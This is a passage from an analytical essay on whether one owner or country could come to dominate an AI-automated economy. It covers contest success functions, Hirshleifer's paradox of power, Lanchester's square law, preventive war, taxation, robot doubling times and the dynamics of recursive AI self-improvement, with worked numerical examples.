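In the growth models above, owners keep whatever they accumulate. If owners can also take one another's wealth by force, the size ratio depends on who would win a fight as well as on who grows faster. A *contest success function* converts the resources that two sides commit to a fight into each side's share of the prize, or its probability of winning the whole prize. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) point out in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that a peaceful settlement depends partly on how well each side has armed, so the function can also describe sides that never fight.

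The most common version, the *ratio form*, gives a side that commits x against an opponent's y a share of

x^m / (x^m + y^m),

where m measures how decisive superior resources are. A side with twice its opponent's resources gets 59 percent when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1 and 80 percent when m is 2. If two actors put equal fractions of their wealth into a fight over everything they own, the fight turns a size ratio of R into R^m. It narrows the gap when m is below 1 and widens it when m is above 1. With m at 2, six such fights would turn a 10 percent lead into a ratio of more than 100.

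The value of m for real wars is unknown. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) wrote in *Economics of Conflict* that they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions.

### When the difference in forces matters

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' forces. A side's share is then

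1 / (1 + e^(k × (y − x))),

where k measures how much each extra unit matters. With k at 0.02, a side with 100 units gets 73 percent against an opponent with 50. If both double their forces, it gets 88 percent, and if both double again, 98 percent. Under the ratio form with m at 1, it would get 67 percent each time. So if the difference form holds and k stays constant, equal growth makes the larger side militarily dominant even though the size ratio never changes.

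Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits wars with places to hide, poor information and tired victors, where the loser can keep something. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything, so both sides always arm.

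Under the difference form, one side may prefer to commit nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits 66 units and the second commits none, but the second still gets 7 percent. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that the model always has a single equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

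### The paradox of power

The two sides need not commit equal fractions of their resources. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argued that the poorer side often improves its relative position because it has more reason to fight. It gains little from increasing its own production compared with seizing part of what the richer side produces.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a simple version. Each side divides its resources between production and arms. Everything the two produce goes into a common pool, P, which they divide by the ratio form. Let the leader spend a on arms and the follower b, and let p be the leader's share. Moving one more unit from production to arms costs the leader p, its share of the lost output. It also raises the leader's share of the pool by m × p × (1 − p)/a. The leader stops arming when the gain equals the cost, and the follower does the same, which gives

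a = m × (1 − p) × P and b = m × p × P.

The side with the smaller share therefore arms more. But the contest function gives the larger share to the side with more arms, so both conditions can hold only if a equals b. Each side then spends m/(m + 1) times their average resources on arms.

If the leader has 200 units, the follower has 100 and m is 1, each spends 75 on arms, which is 37.5 percent of the leader's resources and 75 percent of the follower's. Together they produce 150, and each gets 75. The follower's share rises from a third to a half, but both sides would have been richer if they had spent nothing on arms and kept their own output.

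The two sides' final incomes become fully equal only if the follower starts with more than m/(m + 2) of the leader's resources, which is one third when m is 1 and one half when m is 2. A poorer follower spends everything on arms and still gets less than half of the total income. The table shows the ratio of the two sides' final incomes, calculated from the same model.

| Leader's resources divided by follower's | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
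|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 9 | 32 | 117 |

In this model, conflict can widen the gap only if m is above 3, and even then only for some starting ratios.

The result depends on putting all output into the common pool and on how productive each side is. If both sides have equal resources but one produces four times as much from each unit, the more productive side gets only a third of the pool when m is 1, because it gives up more output for each unit it puts into arms. An AI leader whose machines were as good at making weapons as at producing output would not have this handicap. The type of conflict may matter too. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model groups that fight each other while their members fight among themselves, and find that the paradox holds within groups but not between them.

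Laboratory tests support the basic reasoning. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 experiments with 279 people and found evidence of the paradox. Anderton and Carter (1997), in *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict*, tested a related model in which how much is seized depends on how effective attack is compared with defence. Most players came close to the predicted behaviour within a few rounds. But experimenters set the contest's decisiveness, m, so these tests measure how people respond to m and not how large it is in a real war.

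### When battle amplifies a lead

The engineer Frederick Lanchester's equations, published in 1916, describe a much more decisive kind of fighting. Every unit can fire at any enemy unit and destroys enemies at a constant rate. If x and y are the numbers of units and q_x and q_y measure how effective each unit is, then

dx/dt = −q_y × y and dy/dt = −q_x × x.

Multiplying the first equation by q_x × x and the second by q_y × y makes their right-hand sides equal. It follows that

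q_x × x² − q_y × y²

stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its size, which is *Lanchester's square law*.

If 200 units fight 100 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force has √(200² − 100²), or 173, left, a loss of 27. A force of 110 also destroys a force of 100, but has only 46 left. In this model, one battle turns a 10 percent lead into dominance, whereas growth alone takes 59 doublings when ε is 0.1.

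Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's result is the limit of the ratio form as m goes to infinity, since the stronger side always wins. The law exaggerates the larger side's advantage when units can't all fire at once. If they fight one on one, both sides lose equal numbers, and a force of 200 that beats 100 has 100 left. Nuclear weapons also limit the advantage of size, because a few that survive an attack can still destroy the attacker's cities.

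### Attacking before the odds get worse

A follower that expects to be outgrown may do better by fighting now than by waiting. Suppose two sides have equal incomes, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of their combined income and give the winner the rest. Each side values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, and m is 1. If their combined annual income is 1, a permanent income of that size is worth 20, and fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 to the follower.

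If the follower waits a year, it can still fight, but with worse odds. When the leader grows at 5 percent and the follower at 3, the follower's chance of winning falls only to 49.5 percent, and the option to fight next year is worth 7.5. The follower will wait if it gets about half of this year's combined income, and it already earns that much.

When the leader is a saver who doubles its wealth in a year and the follower is a spender who grows at half that rate, the follower's chance falls to 41 percent and the option is worth 6.3. Waiting is worthwhile only if the follower gets 1.7 times their combined income this year. The follower earns half of that combined income itself, so the leader would have to pay it another 1.2 times the combined income, which is more than twice what the leader earns.

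The leader could instead promise the follower a large share of future income, but once it is stronger it has little reason to keep the promise. Political scientists, notably Robert Powell, call this a *commitment problem*. It can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that fighting changes the two sides' positions far into the future, so a side that cares more about the future may be more willing to fight.

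This calculation assumes that total income is constant. Growth makes the future more valuable, which strengthens the follower's reason to attack. Fast growth also makes the damage quicker to repair, since an economy that doubles every year replaces a lost fifth of its capital in about four months.

Fast growth also leaves less time to act. At a return of 10 percent, the saver takes 14 years to become twice as rich as the spender. A government or army that needs six months to prepare can wait until the saver is almost twice as rich and still act before the saver reaches that point. If ε is 1 and the saver's initial doubling time is one year, the saver is twice as rich as the spender after less than a year and 100 times as rich nearly six months later. To act before the saver is twice as rich, the same government or army must start preparing when the saver is only 24 percent ahead. It must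 then rely on a growth forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, it could start a war over a lead that would never have become dominant.

### Coalitions of followers

Followers can improve their odds by joining forces. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of all resources and two followers have 30 percent each. When m is 1, the leader gets 40 percent of the prize whether the followers fight separately or together. When m is 2, it gets 47 percent if all three fight one another and 31 percent if the followers unite.

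Under the square law, the outcome of a war can depend on whether the followers fight together. Two followers with 100 units each beat a leader with 150 if they fight together, and have 132 units left. If the leader fights them one at a time, it beats both and has 50 left. The leader therefore gains a lot by buying off one follower until it has defeated the other.

Coalition members must also divide what they win. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that forming groups generally reduces the total cost of conflict, even when members later fight over the prize. But if managing these internal disputes is costly, a single group that includes everyone is usually not the most efficient arrangement.

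Once the leader has more than half of all resources, it is stronger than a coalition of everyone else. In the earlier example, where American output doubled every year and everyone else's doubled every two years, the United States reached that point in a little over three years.

### Taxation as lawful seizure

A state can take some of the leader's income without fighting. Hirshleifer uses the paradox of power to explain why political systems redistribute income from rich to poor. Voting also gives poorer people influence that doesn't depend on their wealth.

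Even a modest tax can prevent dominance if the state divides the revenue equally. Suppose the saver and the spender both pay 20 percent of their income, each gets half the revenue, and the spender consumes half of its income after the tax and transfer. If both earn the same rate of return, the saver levels off at about 9 times the spender's size. With a 2 percent tax, the ratio levels off just below 100. The rate of return doesn't affect this limit, because tax revenue rises as fast as income. Even with ε at 1, a 20 percent tax limits the ratio to about 17.

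An annual wealth tax at a fixed rate limits the ratio less when returns are higher. At a return of 10 percent, a 2 percent tax with equally divided revenue stops the ratio at about 5. At a return of 100 percent, the ratio climbs to 50 under the same tax. Holding it at 2 would require an annual tax of 6.7 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second.

These limits hold only while the state can collect the tax. Boyce and Bruner (2009) show that a king who uses a tax to fund the protection of property can eliminate conflict, but has an incentive to keep the surplus. Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that modern states can make longer-lasting commitments to secure property because laws, checks and balances, and bureaucracies restrain rulers. Such restraints could reduce the commitment problem by protecting a follower's tax revenue as well as a leader's fortune.

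A rich taxpayer can still lobby against the tax. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe lobbying with a contest function that multiplies one side's effort by a built-in advantage. If m is 1 and the legal system gives the tax's supporters a 9 to 1 advantage, a leader who spends nine times as much as the supporters has a 50 percent chance of repealing the tax. A leader who spends 100 times as much has a 92 percent chance.

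### Leaders with better AI

Davidson does not consider force in the argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Binder expects automated production to become military power, because machines could build the weapons and increasingly operate them. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the production of its rival. Under the square law, the leading country could destroy an equally well-equipped rival while losing about 3 percent of its own force.

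Binder also thinks automation would weaken the political basis for taxing the leader. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government with automated factories and weapons would no longer need citizens for either role, and might ignore them as some oil-rich governments do. Binder does not consider this inevitable, since automation could also supply everyone with houses and hospitals.

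Discussing Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how much protection other countries would have. Kokotajlo argued that a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, has been enough for a small country to beat a large one. If AI made progress 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal a 50-year lead at the earlier pace. Under the square law, a country with 5 percent of the world's forces would need units 361 times as effective as its opponents' to match the rest of the world combined.

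Davidson doubted that industry would grow fast enough for a six-month lead to have such an effect. He also pointed out that other governments could tax the leader's factories on their territory and use the money to buy AI and new technology. Kokotajlo agreed that these governments would collect a lot of tax if the leader let them, but thought the leader would refuse to sell anything that could threaten its position.

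If other countries believed Kokotajlo, they would have a strong reason to attack or blockade the leader during those six months. He also thought the leader would eventually have to turn its economic advantage into control of territory or resources in space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. Countries that foresaw this would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint.

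## How long dominance takes under different assumptions

Other countries can attack a leader, tax it or unite against it only while they are still strong enough, so it matters whether dominance takes centuries, years or months. In the hyperbolic equation, the blow-up time is

T = initial doubling time / (ε × 0.693).

For two owners who reinvest equally, T is also a good estimate of the time to dominance. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead becomes 100 times as large as the follower after 98 percent of T when ε is 0.1, and even closer to T when ε is higher. When ε is zero, the ratio between equal savers stays constant, but a saver who reinvests everything still becomes 100 times as rich as a spender who reinvests half. The table gives T for the equal savers and the time to a ratio of 100 for the saver and the spender.

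| Case | Leader's doublings until R = 100 | Initial doubling time of 25 years | 1 year | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal saving, ε = 0.1 | 59 | 361 years | 14.4 years | 14.4 months |
| Equal saving, ε = 0.5 | 15 | 72 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 months |
| Equal saving, ε = 1 | 10 | 36 years | 17 months | 6 weeks |
| Saver and spender, ε = 0 | 13.3 | 332 years | 13.3 years | 13.3 months |

A doubling time of 25 years corresponds to growth of 2.8 percent a year, so at today's pace even the fastest case takes more than a generation.

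Dominance within months can happen in two ways. One is a large own-size exponent, which works even if everyone saves equally. But if ε is 1 and the leader starts with a doubling time of one month, it must be doubling every 45 minutes by the time the ratio reaches 100. The other is a shared factor that speeds up everyone's growth, combined with unequal saving. In that case, nothing has to grow faster than a steady doubling every month.

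For the saver and the spender, the time to dominance depends little on whether increasing returns are private or shared. If wealth initially doubles in a year, dominance takes 7.8 years when ε is 0.1 and 9.1 years when ψ is 0.1. With exponents of 0.5, the times are 2.7 and 3.3 years.

### How fast machines could build machines

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could double in number if AI did all the cognitive work but physical technology stayed as it is. One of their methods compares factories' output with the value of their buildings and machines. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half of their physical capital. If all of that output had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Human labour accounts for roughly half of the cost of production, but automated factories could run day and night. They think better management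 by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about 40,000 dollars a year. A robot that works around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth 240,000 dollars a year. If it costs 100,000 dollars, it pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on renting an existing factory. Building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

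Davidson and Hadshar give only rough figures. At one point in the same appendix, they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the actual number of robots in the world took six years.

Binder uses *input-output tables*, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. A hypothetical industry that makes its own equipment shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of materials and requires 80 cents of equipment, of which 5 percent wears out every year. After paying for materials and replacing worn-out equipment, the industry has 56 cents of each dollar left. If it spends all of this on new equipment, capacity grows by 70 percent a year and doubles in about a year.

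The real tables cover 402 industries that depend on one another, so steel output can't double unless electricity and machine tools keep up. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together. Binder applies his method to the 2017 tables, with robots and chips in place of workers, and finds that output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. A tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips would hardly change the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output.

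Binder also estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If we take 12 and 20 months literally as the doubling times of the saver and the spender, dominance takes between 16 and 17 years instead of 13.3. The rounding in "roughly every year" could account for the difference.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Binder was one of two people who suggested that Davidson and Hadshar compare factories' output with their capital, and both calculations use official American statistics about production designed for human workers.

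Both estimates leave out the first years after automation becomes possible. Today's economy makes few autonomous robots and has few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The times in the table would therefore be several years longer if counted from when AI first matches human workers.

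### Whether doubling times keep shrinking

Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they produce more of them. If robots become half as expensive to build, they can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The number is about three for the American economy as a whole, between one and ten for most industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to be between one and five for robots.

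If the growth rate doubles with every three doublings in size, the exponent is 1/3. If it takes between one and five doublings, the exponent is between 1 and 0.2. This is an aggregate exponent if every manufacturer learns from the others' experience, and an own-size exponent to the extent that each keeps what it learns private.

If everyone shares the lessons and the saver's wealth initially doubles in a year, dominance takes 6.6 years with an exponent of 0.2, 4.7 years with 1/3 and 1.8 years with 1. With an exponent of 1/3, the saver's wealth is doubling every three weeks by the end.

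Davidson and Hadshar assume that the number of robots can grow a billionfold, so they extrapolate further, to doubling times of a few hours in their median case. The rest of the economy can double only about 13 times before energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Over those doublings, an exponent of 1/3 shortens the doubling time from a year to about 16 days, and an exponent of 0.2 shortens it to eight weeks.

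In good conditions, rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. From this, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast complex machines could copy themselves.

A minimum doubling time of six weeks would prevent dominance between two equal savers who start 10 percent apart, with ε at 1 and an initial doubling time of one year. The ratio of their wealth would stop rising at 2.4, leaving the follower with 29 percent of the total. The same minimum would barely delay the saver with an aggregate exponent of 1/3, who would become 100 times as rich as the spender after 4.8 years instead of 4.7.

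### The research equation

The other main source of acceleration is AI that improves AI. The standard model adapts an equation that Charles Jones proposed for technology in general in 1995. In the notation of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because two researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. As before, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

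If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many of them the available computers can run. That number is the product of computing power, C, and efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the hyperbolic equation with λ − β in place of ε. Efficiency becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, which means that an improvement speeds up research by adding to research effort more than it slows research by using up an easy idea.

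Historical growth rates give some information about the ratio λ/β, because when efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for the main stage of training at small scale to tenfold for the whole process. They also cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips.

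If research effort grew as fast as the stock of chips, λ/β is between 0.34 and 1.93. At the lower figure, software progress would slow down even after full automation. At the higher figure, the exponent λ − β could be as large as 0.48, since λ is at most 1. With that exponent, if efficiency were growing tenfold a year when AI took over all the research, it would become infinite about 11 months later. So the published estimates are compatible both with a software explosion in less than a year and with none at all.

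More efficient software lets a developer run more AI systems on the same chips, but to gain a larger share of the world's wealth, the developer still has to sell those systems' work or use it to build something. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The narrow ability could accelerate while the broad ones don't, for example because AI learns quickly when a computer can check its answers but lacks data on other kinds of work.

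A developer's own-size exponent could come from its revenue as well as from secret algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company can have its own economic feedback, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. That loop would still be the company's own even if its algorithms leaked.

### Feedback through the whole economy

The research equation holds computing power constant. When higher output pays for more chips and factories, several stocks grow together and each can speed up the others. Davidson and colleagues' condition for acceleration combines these effects in a table, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in one stock raises the yearly additions to another. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1.

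For illustration, suppose 1 percent more software efficiency raises yearly software improvements by 0.7 percent and yearly additions to the stock of chips by 0.4 percent, while 1 percent more chips raises chip additions by 0.7 percent and software improvements by 0.4 percent. If only one stock could grow, its growth rate would fall over time, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both stocks rise by 1 percent, the additions to each rise by 1.1 percent. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, and growth accelerates with an exponent of 0.1.

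Davidson and colleagues' simulation produces a singularity within six years even when there are tasks AI can't yet do, as long as AI takes them over fast enough. In a single hyperbolic equation, the solution becomes infinite in six years if the exponent is 0.5 and the initial doubling time is about two years, or if the exponent is 0.1 and the initial doubling time is five months.

### What could slow the feedback down

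Constant exponents imply that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out a change before they know what to change next. Some steps in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work.

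Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. If it improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual explosion follows. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it improves slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. He thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than humans because they can share code and experimental records immediately, but that this could be a large one-time gain. Nobody has measured how the limit changes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more pessimistic and predicts that additional agents and computing power will duplicate so much work that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

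This objection weakens the case for acceleration much more than the case for annual doubling. Binder's calculation assumes no research, and the saver needs only fast growth, which doesn't have to accelerate.

More generally, tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models progress as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. If research consists of steps that must follow one another and humans still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI makes research only ten times faster. Software has similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that each use half of the total computing power. Reducing one process's use to zero only doubles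 overall efficiency, and the acceleration ends.

Binder argues that a few such tasks wouldn't matter much in physical production, because workers could move to them from the jobs that machines had taken over. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. That limit might still end growth before one owner became dominant. When the combined wealth of the saver and the spender has grown 20-fold, the saver is 5.8 times as rich as the spender, who still has 15 percent of the total. Binder expects someone to automate the last tasks before then.

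The time each feedback loop takes also limits acceleration. Ord points out that AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, while improving the main stage of training takes months and replacing today's chipmaking technology might take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI's performance, so he expects their benefits to run out unless the slower ones also improve.

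### Measurements in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI capabilities into one score. The acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that each point has raised productivity by around 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared, and they see evidence that this figure has been rising.

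So the loop has about three fifths of the strength it needs. A loop of that strength can still speed things up considerably. By the logic of their model, if 60 percent of each gain in efficiency comes back as a further gain, the total effect of any outside improvement is

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times as large as it would be without feedback. If the loop kept this strength, software would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as the growth of human staff and computing power alone would make it, but it wouldn't accelerate indefinitely.

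*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback in AI self-improvement with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements build on one another when the number is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without changing this number, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that AI is in a self-amplifying regime.

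The 9 percent estimate is uncertain. Two of the people who made it, in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Developers publish no figures on how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, and few on how many technical advances AI has produced.

*RSI Is the New AGI* collects sceptical reactions to Anthropic's account of AI-driven productivity. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw the account as a mixture of marketing and sincere belief, and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an automation company, thought a lack of data and computing power would be an obstacle. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI report on how much its researchers now rely on coding agents.

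The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of research. If researchers spent 30 percent of their time writing code and AI took over 80 percent of that without needing any of their time, it would free up 24 percent of their time and they could do about 32 percent more work. The gain would be smaller if they also had to wait for experiments to finish.

Even good measurements would not settle the long-run outcome, because growth that is accelerating now need not lead to a blow-up. Ord suggests requiring developers to report how long each round of feedback takes, since that determines whether an explosion can continue.

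### Which assumption matters most

In the base case, the saver and the spender begin with equal wealth, the saver's wealth doubles every year, the spender reinvests half its income, and neither exponent is above zero. Dominance then takes 13.3 years. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Years until R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of income the spender reinvests | 0 to 0.9 | 6.6 to 66 |
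| Initial doubling time | 5 months to 2 years | 5.5 to 27 |
| Aggregate exponent, ψ | 0 to 0.5 | 13.3 to 3.3 |
| Own-size exponent, ε | 0 to 0.1 | 13.3 to 7.8 |

The doubling time ranges from the result of the simplest robot calculation to Binder's figure for an economy without fossil fuels. If full automation never happens and the economy keeps doubling every 25 years, dominance takes 332 years. The range for ε reflects what larger fortunes and firms seem to gain from their size today.

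Once the economy is automated, the spender's reinvestment rate has the largest effect. The number of doublings required is

6.64 / (1 − s),

where s is the fraction the spender reinvests. It doubles when s rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and it has no upper limit as s approaches 1.

If physical limits end growth, the reinvestment rate can decide whether dominance happens at all. If growth ends after about 13 doublings, a spender who reinvests half its income ends up with around 1 percent of the total. Reinvesting 80 percent would leave it with about 14 percent, and reinvesting 90 percent would leave it with 28 percent. Shorter doubling times would bring these final shares sooner but wouldn't change them.

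Binder expects the countries and companies that control the machines to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. If he is right, they would reinvest at similar rates, and none would displace the others just by saving more. Private owners whose property is secure face no such pressure. A family can consume half its income for decades without anyone defeating it, so large differences in saving are more likely among individuals than among states.

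For owners who save equally, the outcome depends mainly on ε. If wealth initially doubles in one year and the doubling time has no minimum, a 10 percent lead becomes dominance after 17 months if ε is 1 and never does if ε is zero. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 14 years, but that would require 59 doublings, far more than the Earth can support.

The saver's wealth must double every 27 days on average to reach 100 times the spender's within a year. If the spender reinvests nothing, doubling every 55 days is enough. Both are much faster than the initial estimates of Binder and of Davidson and Hadshar, and close to the speeds they consider possible only after technology has improved greatly.
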